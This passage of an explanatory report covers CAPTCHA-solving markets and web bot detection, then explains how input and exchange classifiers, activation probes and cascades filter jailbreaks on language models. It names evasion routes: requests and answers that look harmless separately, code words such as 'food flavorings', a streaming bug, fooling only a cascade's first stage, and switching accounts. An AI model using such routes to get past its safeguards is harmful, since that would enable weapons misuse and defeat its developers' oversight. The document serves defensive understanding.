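Changing the puzzle had been enough to defeat Xrumer, but DeCaptcher only had to add a new way to submit pictures and a line of instructions for its workers. Any puzzle that ordinary visitors can understand at a glance is also easy to explain to a hired worker, so a website can't solve this problem by inventing a better puzzle.

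### Selling human behaviour

Around 2013, CAPTCHA providers began judging visitors' behaviour as well as their answers. This should have hurt the solving services, because a worker who just receives a picture and sends back a word gives the provider no mouse movements to examine.

The services responded by sending workers the details of the page instead of the picture. The worker's software now loads the puzzle directly from the CAPTCHA provider, as if the worker were visiting the customer's target site. The worker solves it, and the service forwards the resulting token, a short-lived proof of a pass, to the customer. The provider sees human behaviour because a person is solving the puzzle. Customer and worker can also share details of their connections and browsers so that they look like a single visitor. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), which proposes a CAPTCHA meant to resist such services, attributes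 the weakness to the fact that the token isn't tied to the device used to solve the puzzle.

This arrangement also helped researchers, because the services had to tell each worker's computer which website the customer was attacking. For *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues (2024) signed up as workers at two services, 2Captcha and 9kw, and recorded these details for 92 days between March and August 2023. Their software spoiled each task before a puzzle could load, so they neither helped the attackers nor paid the services. The services never banned their accounts.

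With only four worker accounts, Nguyen and colleagues recorded 425,257 attacks on 1,417 sites. About 255,000 of these, or 60%, were aimed at Twitter, mostly to create accounts. The next most common targets were Microsoft's email service, the gaming site Roblox and OpenAI. Spam and scams accounted for about three-quarters of all requests, but customers also wanted concert tickets, visa appointments, driving tests and payouts from class-action settlements. Some were filling in academic surveys. When Nguyen's team contacted the affected researchers, one group replied that bots had completely stalled its survey and that it was giving up on online surveys.

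These figures count attempts, so they don't show whether another worker later solved each puzzle or whether the website caught the attacker some other way. They also come from just two services, one of which supplied about 90% of the requests.

Behaviour checks barely changed the price of hired solving. Nguyen and colleagues found services charging $1 to $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs with behaviour checks, compared with a common price of $2 per thousand for distorted text in 2010. The checks made the job more complicated for the services, but the workers still only had to look at a puzzle and solve it.

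### Whether AI is replacing the workers

In *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023), Jin, Huang and colleagues compared five CAPTCHA-solving services. Four, including 2Captcha, advertised that people did all the work, while the fifth, CapSolver, advertised that AI did. CapSolver was the cheapest for every type of CAPTCHA compared and the fastest for most types. It also succeeded more than 80% of the time on most types. It failed completely on FunCaptcha, the puzzle Twitter used, but so did two of the services that relied on people.

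By 2026 even 2Captcha had switched to using AI models for most of its tasks, with people handling those where the AI has low confidence, according to its entry in Capterra's software directory, *2Captcha Software Pricing, Alternatives & More 2026*. Salman and Bicakci's solver divides its work similarly, but sends difficult pictures to a larger model instead of to people.

In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven services and found speeds that fit this account. On reCAPTCHA v2, Google's checkbox and picture CAPTCHA, every service succeeded in all 100 trials of each version. CapSolver and CapMonster took 4 to 11 seconds, which suggests software, and 2Captcha was nearly as fast. Three other services took 40 to 90 seconds, which is consistent with human workers but could also indicate slower software operating a real browser. Customers can't tell whether a person or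 a program solved the CAPTCHA, and have little reason to care.

The table brings together the prices and wages that these studies reported, in dollars per thousand CAPTCHAs.

| Year | Customers paid | Workers received | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $1–$20 | $0.50–$1 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2012 | $0.70–$1 | $0.35–$1 | Krebs on Security |
| 2023 | $0.40–$3.99 | $0.26 for text, $1 for images | Jin and colleagues |
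| 2026 | $0.10–$5 | not reported | Ousat and colleagues |

The 2012 row covers one service and the 2023 wages come only from 2Captcha, so the table is unreliable for tracking small changes. It does show that CAPTCHA answers have stayed very cheap, even though puzzles are much more elaborate in 2026 than they were in 2010.

The software that competes with workers on price is probably specialised rather than a general AI model. *COGNITION* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 could solve the easier types of CAPTCHA for less than 10 cents each, and that harder types, such as adding up dice, cost ten to a hundred times as much. It compares this with a human price of 0.5 to 2 cents. Most services charge several times less than that, so the comparison makes the model look more competitive than it is. When Teoh and colleagues had their solver, Halligan, work at 2Captcha, one task offered a rate of 0.001,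 apparently a tenth of a cent. Halligan cost about 2.4 cents per challenge, so a worker using it would have lost money on nearly every answer.

That may not last, since Sivakorn and Gottlieb's free models run on an ordinary laptop. Some attackers may already have stopped paying for answers. In *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026), a forum member told the researchers' chatbot that a general AI model had let them create GitHub accounts in bulk without a solving service. This is one person's claim on a criminal forum, but it fits the laboratory findings.

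There is still a market for human solvers. Only two of the seven services that Ousat and colleagues tested accepted hCaptcha, and one of them succeeded only 58% of the time on its harder setting. As software improves, workers will probably get a shrinking share of puzzles, the ones hardest for software.

The services did worst on reCAPTCHA v3, which gives each visitor a risk score based on behaviour and browser instead of setting a puzzle. Their success rates ranged from zero to 63% and averaged 23%, so they could not reliably sell an answer. They had still been trying to sell good scores for some time. Jin and colleagues found that prices for this test varied because workers with higher scores from Google cost more to hire.

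### What an attacker on an AI filter could buy

An access test fails when people can cheaply buy whatever it checks for. CAPTCHAs check for a few seconds of human attention, which is sold very cheaply online. They would have failed for this reason even if computer vision had never improved.

Unlike a CAPTCHA, an input filter checks the request itself. If an attacker hires someone to type a request for help with a biological weapon, the filter is just as likely to block it. No service can therefore sell a way past the filter as DeCaptcher sold answers, which gives filters an advantage over CAPTCHAs.

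An attacker could instead buy a ready-made jailbreak. A CAPTCHA answer works only once, so customers have to keep paying, but a universal jailbreak works repeatedly until the developer fixes the weakness. The seller would have to do all the work in advance and recover the cost before the fix. Sellers of CAPTCHA-solving software had the same problem. The owner of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that he had tried such software but found it "a big waste of time" because new solvers stopped working too quickly.

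Selling to many customers also makes discovery more likely. A website could tell that a software solver was in wide use because the overall pass rate changed, and an AI developer has more chances to notice a jailbreak that hundreds of people are using. A mass market in jailbreaks against well-monitored models may therefore be hard to sustain. But a seller could avoid this exposure by finding one customer who will pay a great deal, and the people these filters are mainly meant to stop may be that kind of customer.

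Accounts are easier to sell. Developers can watch for users who repeatedly trigger a filter, but this works less well if an attacker can switch accounts after every few failures. Solving services already help people open AI accounts in bulk. Nguyen and colleagues recorded 9,980 requests aimed at OpenAI and classed them as abuse of offers, which often means signing up many times to collect free trials. Their data doesn't suggest that these customers wanted to get past a filter, but accounts opened for free credit would also work for that.

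Finally, an attacker could buy access that somebody else has earned. If a developer gives its most sensitive capabilities only to verified biologists, access depends on who is asking as well as what they ask, and a biologist's login becomes worth buying or stealing. Such logins are much scarcer than people who can solve a CAPTCHA and should cost far more, though an attacker might need only one.

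## How websites moved from puzzles to behaviour and identity

reCAPTCHA v3, the test that solving services handled worst, has no puzzle. It is part of a wider move from testing what visitors can do to judging how they behave. More recently, browser makers and network companies have worked on ways for a third party to vouch for visitors, so that websites need to infer less from behaviour.

reCAPTCHA v3, which has no puzzle, is now the most common test among the large CAPTCHA services. Ousat and colleagues searched the home pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found one of four major services on 35,786 of them. Two-thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3. The search missed sites that put a CAPTCHA only on sign-up or payment pages.

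### How a risk score reaches the website

The change began with reCAPTCHA v2, which shows a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot". Visitors who look trustworthy get a tick as soon as they click it, while others get a grid of pictures. Google dropped the box in reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, which scores each visit from 0.0 (very suspicious) to 1.0 (very probably human). Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, followed in 2022 with Turnstile, which checks the browser in the background and shows at most a small box.

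Nguyen and colleagues read the documentation of six such services and found that they all work in the same way, however differently their makers advertise them. On a site that sells concert tickets, the steps would be:

1. The site registers with a CAPTCHA provider and receives a public key, which identifies the site, and a secret key. Its developers add the provider's script to the ticket page.
2. A visitor opens the page. The script loads in the visitor's browser and starts collecting signals. Because it runs as part of the page, it can follow everything the visitor does there.
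3. The provider may send a puzzle. reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile skip this step.
4. When the visitor solves the puzzle or submits the order, the script sends the provider a summary of the signals, along with any answer.
5. The provider works out a risk score and sends the browser a token, a string of characters that refers to the score without containing it.
6. The browser submits the token with the order. The site's server passes the token and the secret key to the provider.
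7. The provider replies with a yes or no, or with the score itself, and the site decides what to do.

The token is necessary because visitors control their own browsers. If the provider sent the score through the browser, a program could change it from 0.1 to 0.9.

The ticket seller chooses the score below which a visitor is treated as a likely bot. Google's default cut-off for reCAPTCHA v3 is 0.5, and the site can either block visitors who score lower or ask them for more proof. The choice is difficult because a higher cut-off stops more fans as well as more bots.

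### What the signals are

Browserbase's *The CAPTCHA arms race* lists typical signals, which the table groups by kind. Browserbase runs browsers for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in how websites treat them. Each signal is weak on its own, but a provider can check whether the signals agree.

| Signal | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse movement, typing and timing | A person is using the page | Software can learn humanlike patterns |
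| Fonts, graphics and other browser details | The visitor has an ordinary computer | A program can operate an ordinary browser |
| Network address | The visitor is at home, not in a data centre | Attackers can rent home connections |
| Cookies and browsing history | Somebody has used this browser for a long time | The history stays when a program takes over |
| Signed-in account | The provider already knows this user | Accounts can change hands |

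The first signal in the table was easy to imitate under favourable conditions. Ousat and colleagues describe a 2019 program that learned to move the mouse well enough to pass v3 97.4% of the time, in a simplified setting that treated the screen as a grid. A later group trained a program for months on real visits, using the v3 score as feedback, and reached 99.6%. Both projects needed a lot of training, which an attacker may be able to avoid by borrowing someone else's reputation.

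### Borrowing a good reputation

Ousat and colleagues tested this by having the same four AI agents try to log in to test sites from each of four browser setups: an automated browser, ordinary Chrome in a private window, Chrome with a new Google account, and Chrome with an account that somebody had used normally for a long time.

In the first three cases, v3 gave every agent a score of 0.1. With the established account, successful logins scored between 0.7 and 1.0, and each agent got in on at least 18 of 20 attempts. The failures happened because the agent did not finish logging in. Since each agent moved and typed as it had before, the scores must have depended mainly on the account and its history.

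Turnstile admitted one of the four agents in every browser and refused another in every browser. It admitted the other two when they used ordinary Chrome, with or without an account.

The researchers then ran two of the agents with different AI models, using the established account. All of the roughly 700 completed logins scored at least 0.9. A website can't block these agents by raising its cut-off without also blocking genuine customers, who have similar scores.

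An attacker pays a solving service for every answer, but pays for a borrowed account once and can then use it for many attempts. If an established account costs $10 and lasts for 10,000 attempts, it adds a tenth of a cent to each, about the price of a hired answer in 2010. If the provider notices after ten attempts, the account adds a dollar to each.

The experiment doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth. The test sites held nothing worth stealing, and nobody tested how long an account keeps its good score while logging in thousands of times on busy commercial sites. Google can see an account's activity across many websites and might notice such a pattern. The result does show that a good score is weak evidence of a human visitor when somebody has a reason to borrow that score.

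### How often detectors catch AI agents

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tests a range of automated agents against five detectors: reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, Turnstile, FingerprintJS Pro and the company's own Proof of Human. Roundtable found that the detectors differed significantly in how well they told agents from people.

The results of such a comparison depend on which agents are tested, because Turnstile blocked some of the agents that Ousat and colleagues tried and let others through.

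A larger concern is that Roundtable sells one of the products it tested. Its sales page, *Invisible, continuous verification*, advertises that Proof of Human detects 98.8% of agents and wrongly flags 0.2% of legitimate users. The page also describes scoring built for surveys and sign-up forms, so the product may do less well on other kinds of page.

Another vendor's test has the same weakness. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports a test by the company Resemble AI, which found that six existing tools missed most disguised agents while its own product caught at least 98.8%. Resemble AI gave neither a sample size nor the share of people its product mistakes for agents. The 98.8% figure means little without that share, because a detector could catch every agent by flagging every visitor.

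*FP-Agent* (2026), a research paper on AI agents that browse the web, gives a reason to expect some tools to detect few of them. These agents use real browsers, so they often lack the usual technical signs of a bot. The paper also found that behaviour remains critical for detecting them reliably. Behaviour checks therefore still have some value against agents that haven't been trained to act like people, though the work on mouse movements suggests that they could be.

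### A doubtful score leads back to a puzzle

Even a very accurate detector produces many doubtful cases. If Roundtable's advertised figures are correct and 1% of a shop's million visitors are agents, the detector would flag 9,880 agents and 1,980 people, so one flagged visitor in six would be a potential customer. Few shops would want to turn all of these people away, so they give flagged visitors another chance.

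That second chance is often an image puzzle. reCAPTCHA v2 shows one automatically when the first check is inconclusive. Version 3 never does, but the website can add one for visitors with low scores. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call this fallback the weakest link. Their free models got past it in 92.6% of sessions without the help of a good reputation.

A short calculation shows how much the fallback matters. Let *a* be the share of bots that get a good score and *f* the share of the rest that pass the puzzle. The total share of bots that get in is

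*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*

If the score stops 90% of bots and *f* is 0.926, this comes to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.926, or about 93%. Even a score that stopped every bot would only reduce the total to 92.6%. To reduce it much further, the website would have to strengthen the fallback, for example by limiting attempts, or replace it with something other than a puzzle.

hCaptcha (2026), which sells puzzles, says that its challenges remain effective partly because they raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down. Puzzles also give the provider more behaviour to examine, since visitors have to click or drag to solve them. Both points are reasonable, but a bot could still pass given enough time, so they don't show that puzzles can tell people from programs.

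### Vouching for the device

Alternatively, websites can ask for evidence that the visitor can't easily produce alone. With device attestation, the manufacturer confirms that a request comes from genuine hardware running approved software. Apple introduced a version called Private Access Tokens in 2022, which relies on a protected chip in the device, as Cloudflare explains. Each device receives a limited number of tokens, and the browser can send one to a website so that the user doesn't have to solve a CAPTCHA.

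Apple's tokens build on Privacy Pass, a protocol designed to keep anyone from using the tokens to follow a person between websites. It relies on a kind of signature that the signer gives without seeing what it signs. In the textbook version, the issuer has a public number *e* and a secret number *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number (all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large fixed number). The browser then does the following:

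1. It picks a random token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends the issuer *m* × *r*ᵉ.
2. The issuer signs by raising this to the power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ × *r*.
3. The browser divides by *r* and keeps *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on *m*.

The issuer has never seen *m*. When the browser later presents *m* and its signature, a website can check the signature by raising *m*ᵈ to the power *e*, but even the issuer can't tell which user received that token.

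Attestation shows that a device is genuine, not that a person is using it, so an attacker can still run programs on real phones. But each device gets a limited number of tokens, so an attacker who wants more visits has to obtain more devices, which cost far more than CAPTCHA answers.

Google proposed a broader scheme, Web Environment Integrity, which would have told websites which browser, operating system and device a visitor used. It abandoned the idea in 2023 after strong public opposition. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argues that websites could have accepted only browsers on an approved list, making it almost impossible to launch a new browser. Mozilla also objects to Apple's tokens because widespread use would make access to the web depend on expensive hardware from a few companies.

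### Identities for bots and people

Websites increasingly want to admit some bots. An AI agent that books a flight for its user brings the airline a sale, but it can look much like a program that hoards seats. Many bots identify themselves only by a name in the request, which any program can copy. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers testing stolen passwords made 414,210 visits to one marketplace while posing as AI agents. Elsewhere, a real agent presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

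Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard that Browserbase supports, deals with the first kind of deception. The bot's operator signs its requests with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. An impostor can copy the bot's name but can't produce the signature. The website then decides whether to trust that operator.

The standard can't force agents to sign, so a malicious agent can leave out the signature and pretend to be a person. Websites therefore still have to examine every visitor without a signature. Signed identities mostly help honest bots get better treatment. They also shift some of the judgement to whoever decides which operators deserve trust. Browserbase is developing its version with Cloudflare.

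Proof of personhood aims to show that a real human is behind an account, ideally without revealing who. To limit each person to one credential, an issuer has to recognise people who apply twice, usually by checking official documents or biometrics. *Problems*, an anonymous review of these methods, says that AI now passes checks that compare an identity document with a selfie, and that such checks collect more information than is needed to establish that someone is human.

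Even a perfect check at sign-up would not prevent people from renting out their credentials, much as workers solve CAPTCHAs for pay. A credential that each person can have only once should cost much more than a solved CAPTCHA, particularly if its owner risks losing it, but the renter could use it for longer.

### Counting visits instead of identifying people

A newer proposal, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), tries to avoid most of these checks. Cloudflare announced it in June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla says that bots harm websites mostly by acting at a scale humans can't match, so a website that can limit how much each visitor does doesn't need to know who the visitors are, or even whether they are human.

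A limit works only if it counts something scarce, since an attacker could otherwise create a new identity after reaching it. Mozilla suggests using things that people already have, such as a paid subscription or an account in good standing. A company that sells private internet connections (VPNs) could vouch for its subscribers in this way:

1. The VPN company, called an Anchor in the design, gives the subscriber's browser a small number of endorsements.
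2. When the subscriber visits a new website, the browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential from the Moderator, the party that manages limits for that site. Often this is the site itself.
3. The credential holds a hidden balance. The Moderator can raise it after good behaviour and lower it after abuse, without learning its value or linking one visit to the next.

The website learns only whether the visitor is within its limit. The Moderator doesn't learn which Anchor vouched for them, because that would reveal which services a person uses. It therefore has to give newcomers from every Anchor the same access, set low enough for the least reliable Anchor it accepts. Attackers would look for that Anchor. Mozilla's answer is to collect encrypted statistics that show which Anchors' users cause the most abuse without exposing any individual.

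Whether the limits hold depends on how scarce the identifiers behind them are. Mozilla counts email addresses and phone numbers as naturally scarce, while *Problems* says that they aren't. Their scarcity depends on their price and how many someone needs. The price of a phone number may be too high for someone who wants to post a million advertisements, but it hardly matters to someone who needs one account.

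There is no evidence yet on how PACT performs. *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) confirmed that it was still unavailable at the end of July. *MoLE Architecture* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, uses the same terms and appears to describe the same design. The draft acknowledges that third parties will sometimes vouch for malicious visitors and relies on Moderators to respond when they do.

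### Privacy, exclusion and dependence

Behaviour scores already reduce privacy, because the details that help a provider recognise a trustworthy visitor also help it recognise a particular person. People who use a VPN, private browsing or tracking protection hide some of these details. Mozilla points out that the better they protect themselves, the more they look like bots and the worse websites treat them. Some sites then ask for an email address or a login, which reveals more than the hidden details would have.

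Even a small error rate affects many people at this scale. *The most-seen UI on the Internet* (2026) reports that Cloudflare serves 7.6 billion challenges a day. If 0.1% of them wrongly stopped a visitor, there would be 7.6 million failures a day. Cloudflare redesigned Turnstile and its challenge pages using the strictest level of the web's accessibility standards. Removing the picture puzzle should help blind visitors in particular, but they will face the same barrier on any site that still shows one after a low score.

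Much of this system depends on Google. Its two versions of reCAPTCHA accounted for about 92% of the sites where Ousat and colleagues found a CAPTCHA service. A person with a long history in a Google account may never see a puzzle on those sites, while someone who avoids Google is more likely to get one. This can happen without Google intending it, because a company can judge a visitor more confidently when it already knows a lot about them.

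PACT could reduce that dependence or move it elsewhere. A commentator at ai.rud.is (2026) accepts most of the cryptography but argues that the important question is who may issue tokens. The obvious candidates are large companies that already know their users. People with old devices or unusual browsers could be left out, as could web archives and security researchers whose automated tools have no account anywhere.

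According to the same critique, tokens could become compulsory without anyone deciding that they should. At first, a token would only let its holder skip a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carried one, websites would have better reason to suspect those who didn't, and each site would make entry a little harder for them. Attackers would meanwhile collect and sell tokens. To stop this, issuers would need to limit how many tokens each client gets, and a protected chip is a convenient way to recognise a client. PACT might therefore end up requiring the hardware checks that Mozilla wants to avoid.

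Mozilla has answers to some of these concerns. Any website could act as an Anchor. Each site would choose its Moderator, and each Moderator would choose which Anchors to trust, so a new Anchor could join without a dominant company's permission. Mozilla concedes that Moderators serving many sites would risk centralisation, and that cautious websites might accept only a few familiar Anchors. It also argues that PACT would reveal less than the email addresses and logins that sites now demand.

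Mozilla suggests keeping today's methods, including CAPTCHAs and account creation, for visitors without an endorsement, so that nobody is worse off than now. That works only if websites continue to offer those methods. Websites have a reason to stop when software can pass their CAPTCHAs, and if they did, visitors without an endorsement would have no other way to get access.

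## How input filters on language models work

Websites responded to better CAPTCHA solvers by collecting more evidence about each visitor. AI developers have responded to jailbreaks similarly, but most of their extra evidence comes from the conversation. Early filters checked the request and the answer separately. Newer ones check the two together and also use signals from inside the model writing the answer.

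The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The company described the first version in January 2025 and a much cheaper one in January 2026.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

The "constitution" in *Constitutional Classifiers* is a list of rules in ordinary English, separate from the constitution that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The rules name kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. One example in the paper blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. Without rules about what to allow, a classifier could learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous.

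Anthropic turns the rules into a classifier in five steps:

1. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes requests that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that slip in.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them or applying known jailbreaks. The meaning stays the same, so a harmful example is still harmful.
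3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new attacks, some of them spread over long conversations.
4. Engineers add ordinary harmless text, which they collect from contractors instead of taking it from users' conversations.
5. They train a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

A developer can revise a filter without paying people to label thousands of conversations. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it rewrote the rules, generated new examples and retrained the classifier. Even so, the work took several weeks, including consulting experts and checking that the new classifier still caught harmful requests.

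The model that writes the examples also limits their quality. Real users ask things that no synthetic example resembles, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest training on data closer to real traffic as one way to reduce false positives.

### Stopping an answer partway

The first version had an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier read the whole request and labelled it harmful or harmless. It also learned to block requests for replies in code, because the output classifier did not have access to the request and might not be able to interpret such a reply.

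The output classifier had to work while the model was still writing, so that users could start reading before the answer was complete. A language model writes one token at a time (here a word or part of a word, unlike the tokens that CAPTCHA services issue). After each token, the classifier estimated from the text so far how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

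A single high estimate is enough to end an answer, and the system can't resume it even if the next sentence would have shown that it was harmless. Anthropic's researchers found that the classifier worked better when they accounted for this in training by scoring each answer on the highest estimate so far instead of the latest one.

Filtering also depends on the software around the classifiers. In an early test, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier raised an alarm. One tester's apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on that bug.

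In an automated test on jailbreaks that the classifiers had not been trained on, the protected model refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. On ordinary Claude traffic, the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

### What the threshold decides

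A classifier scores each input, and the developer sets the threshold at which the system blocks it. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A pharmacist's question that scores 0.45 gets through, and so does a disguised weapons request that scores 0.40. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 blocks both. No threshold blocks the weapons request and lets the pharmacist's question through, because the classifier gave the pharmacist's question the higher score.

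A very strict threshold can make a filter look effective against jailbreaks, but it also flags more harmless conversations. To compare designs fairly, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. They could then see which design stopped more attacks while flagging the same share of ordinary conversations.

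Anthropic chose a strict setting for Fable 5, so its filters block a margin of probably harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this margin catches harmful requests that the classifier slightly misjudges. It also makes weak jailbreaks less useful, because a method that only just gets past the filter may unlock only requests in the margin.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. The August biology update was meant to do this with rules that drew finer distinctions. Retraining doesn't always reduce both. In June, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier to stop a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had reported. It blocked that method more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

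### Reading the request with the answer

Attackers learned to exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers. A request and its answer could each look harmless to the classifier that checked it, even though the two together were dangerous. In Anthropic's example, a model refers to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The answer looks like cooking advice unless the reader has also seen the request and knows what the words stand for.

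The exchange classifier closes much of this gap by reading the answer alongside the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier could do this without special training, so they gave it the whole exchange to read.

With the new arrangement, testers found serious jailbreaks less than half as often per attempt as with the two separate classifiers. But it needed 50% more computation, because a larger model now had to process the answers as well as the requests.

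### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues' next design was a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. An alarm from the small classifier only triggers this second check, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users, as long as the larger classifier corrects them.

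In the first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that compute. Once the larger check runs only rarely, further reductions have to come from the small classifier.

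The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The researchers had switched to newer models and made the software more efficient, which cut the large classifier's compute by a factor of three. Adding the first stage cut compute by a further factor of about 1.8.

A cascade can also miss attacks that its stronger classifier would have caught, because the second stage checks only what the first stage flags. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests. This gives some protection against known methods, but an attacker who invents a new one has to fool only the weaker classifier.

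### Probes that read a model's activations

The 2026 system replaced the small classifier with a probe, which needs far less computation. As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. These numbers carry information about what the text means, and the probe is a simple formula that uses them to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work.

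Write ψₜ for the list of activations from all layers at token number *t*. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

Here *w* is the list of weights, which training chooses so that harmful text gets high scores. The score zₜ can be any number, and a standard function turns it into a probability:

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 3 gives about 95%, and a score of −3 gives about 5%.

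A single word can produce a misleading score. "Toxin" might cause a spike in a harmless sentence about food safety. During training, the probe therefore averages its scores over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one of sixteen tokens scores 8 and the rest score −2, the average is about −1.4, which still indicates harmless text. A passage that is harmful throughout keeps the average high. In use, the system keeps a running average weighted toward the newest tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

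Training a probe is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin with several harmless sentences. Weighting every token equally would push the probe to flag those sentences. Cunningham and colleagues weighted each token in proportion to e^z̄ₜ, where z̄ₜ is the token's average score, so a token with an average score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. This weighting barely penalizes the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, but heavily penalizes confident false alarms.

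For a version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, the researchers calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe stopped more than the cascade's small classifier and almost as many as the large one. But it flagged harmless science questions more often, so it is better suited to selecting requests for a second check than to refusing them by itself.

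The probe and the large classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining their scores works better than using either alone. Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can change what a model writes more easily than how it represents the text internally. However, a probe works with the activations of a particular model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new model.

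### What the complete system costs

In the system Anthropic published in January 2026, a probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. The final score is a weighted average of the two:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues measured its refusal rate on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The table compares the result with those of their earlier designs. Computing use is shown relative to the separate classifiers, which are set at 100.

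| Design | Computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper reports a 40-fold cut in compute, from 150 to 3.5. The starting figure is for the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of any design, so the saving looks larger than it would against the others. Compared with the separate classifiers, it is about 29-fold. Either way, the filter now uses little compute, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

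Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025 and describes a drop of 87%. The two figures are hard to compare because the 2025 filter followed rules about chemical weapons alone and ran on different traffic. Much of the improvement also came from something other than the new design, since the researchers' later version of the separate classifiers refused only 0.073% of requests. The final system withstood attacks better than the two designs before it but refused slightly more requests. The 0.05% includes any requests that deserved a refusal, so the false positive rate must be a little lower.

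### Two requests in the cascade

In an example with invented scores, the probe escalates an exchange when its average score rises above −1, and the system refuses when the final score rises above 0.

One user asks why bread dough rises. The probe's average stays around −6 throughout the request and the answer, so the second classifier never runs and the user notices nothing.

A medical student asks how nerve agents stop people breathing and why the antidote helps. Because the subject is close to chemical weapons, the probe's average rises to 1 and the system escalates the exchange to the second classifier. That classifier scores the request and the answer so far at −3 because the text is about treatment. The final score is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.8, so the answer continues.

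Suppose the student then asks how to make the agent. Claude would probably refuse because of its own training, but a jailbreak might get it to start answering. As Claude answers, the probe's score rises to 3 and the classifier's to 2. The final score is now 2.55, and the system stops the answer.

A filter that read only the first question would have had to either block the student's reasonable question or allow it without checking what came next. The cascade can allow the question and still stop the conversation later, which is a large part of why it can be both lenient and hard to get past.

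### Which harms the filters cover

Anthropic's newest models use several filters at once. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the model has the same filter against chemical and biological weapons as the company's other recent frontier models, plus broader filters added for its launch. One of these covers work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic says it doesn't want to help other developers build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards, though the filter also hinders its competitors.

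When a filter flags a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, the request goes to a weaker model. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have a weaker model answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its filters refused some test questions or sent them to Claude Opus 4.8.

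Less capable models get lighter protection. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 cybersecurity filters similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much worse at hacking than Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Opus 5 kept the chemical and biological protections of Opus 4.8.

For many other harms, the model's own training is the first defence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports tests of requests in 16 areas, including illegal drugs and targeted violence, without the filters and monitoring its live service uses. The model handled 94.67% of harmful requests safely on its own, and 99.53% with the standing instructions it receives on Anthropic's chat site. Written instructions alone can therefore make a considerable difference, but the test used single requests and did not measure how well the instructions work during a long attack.

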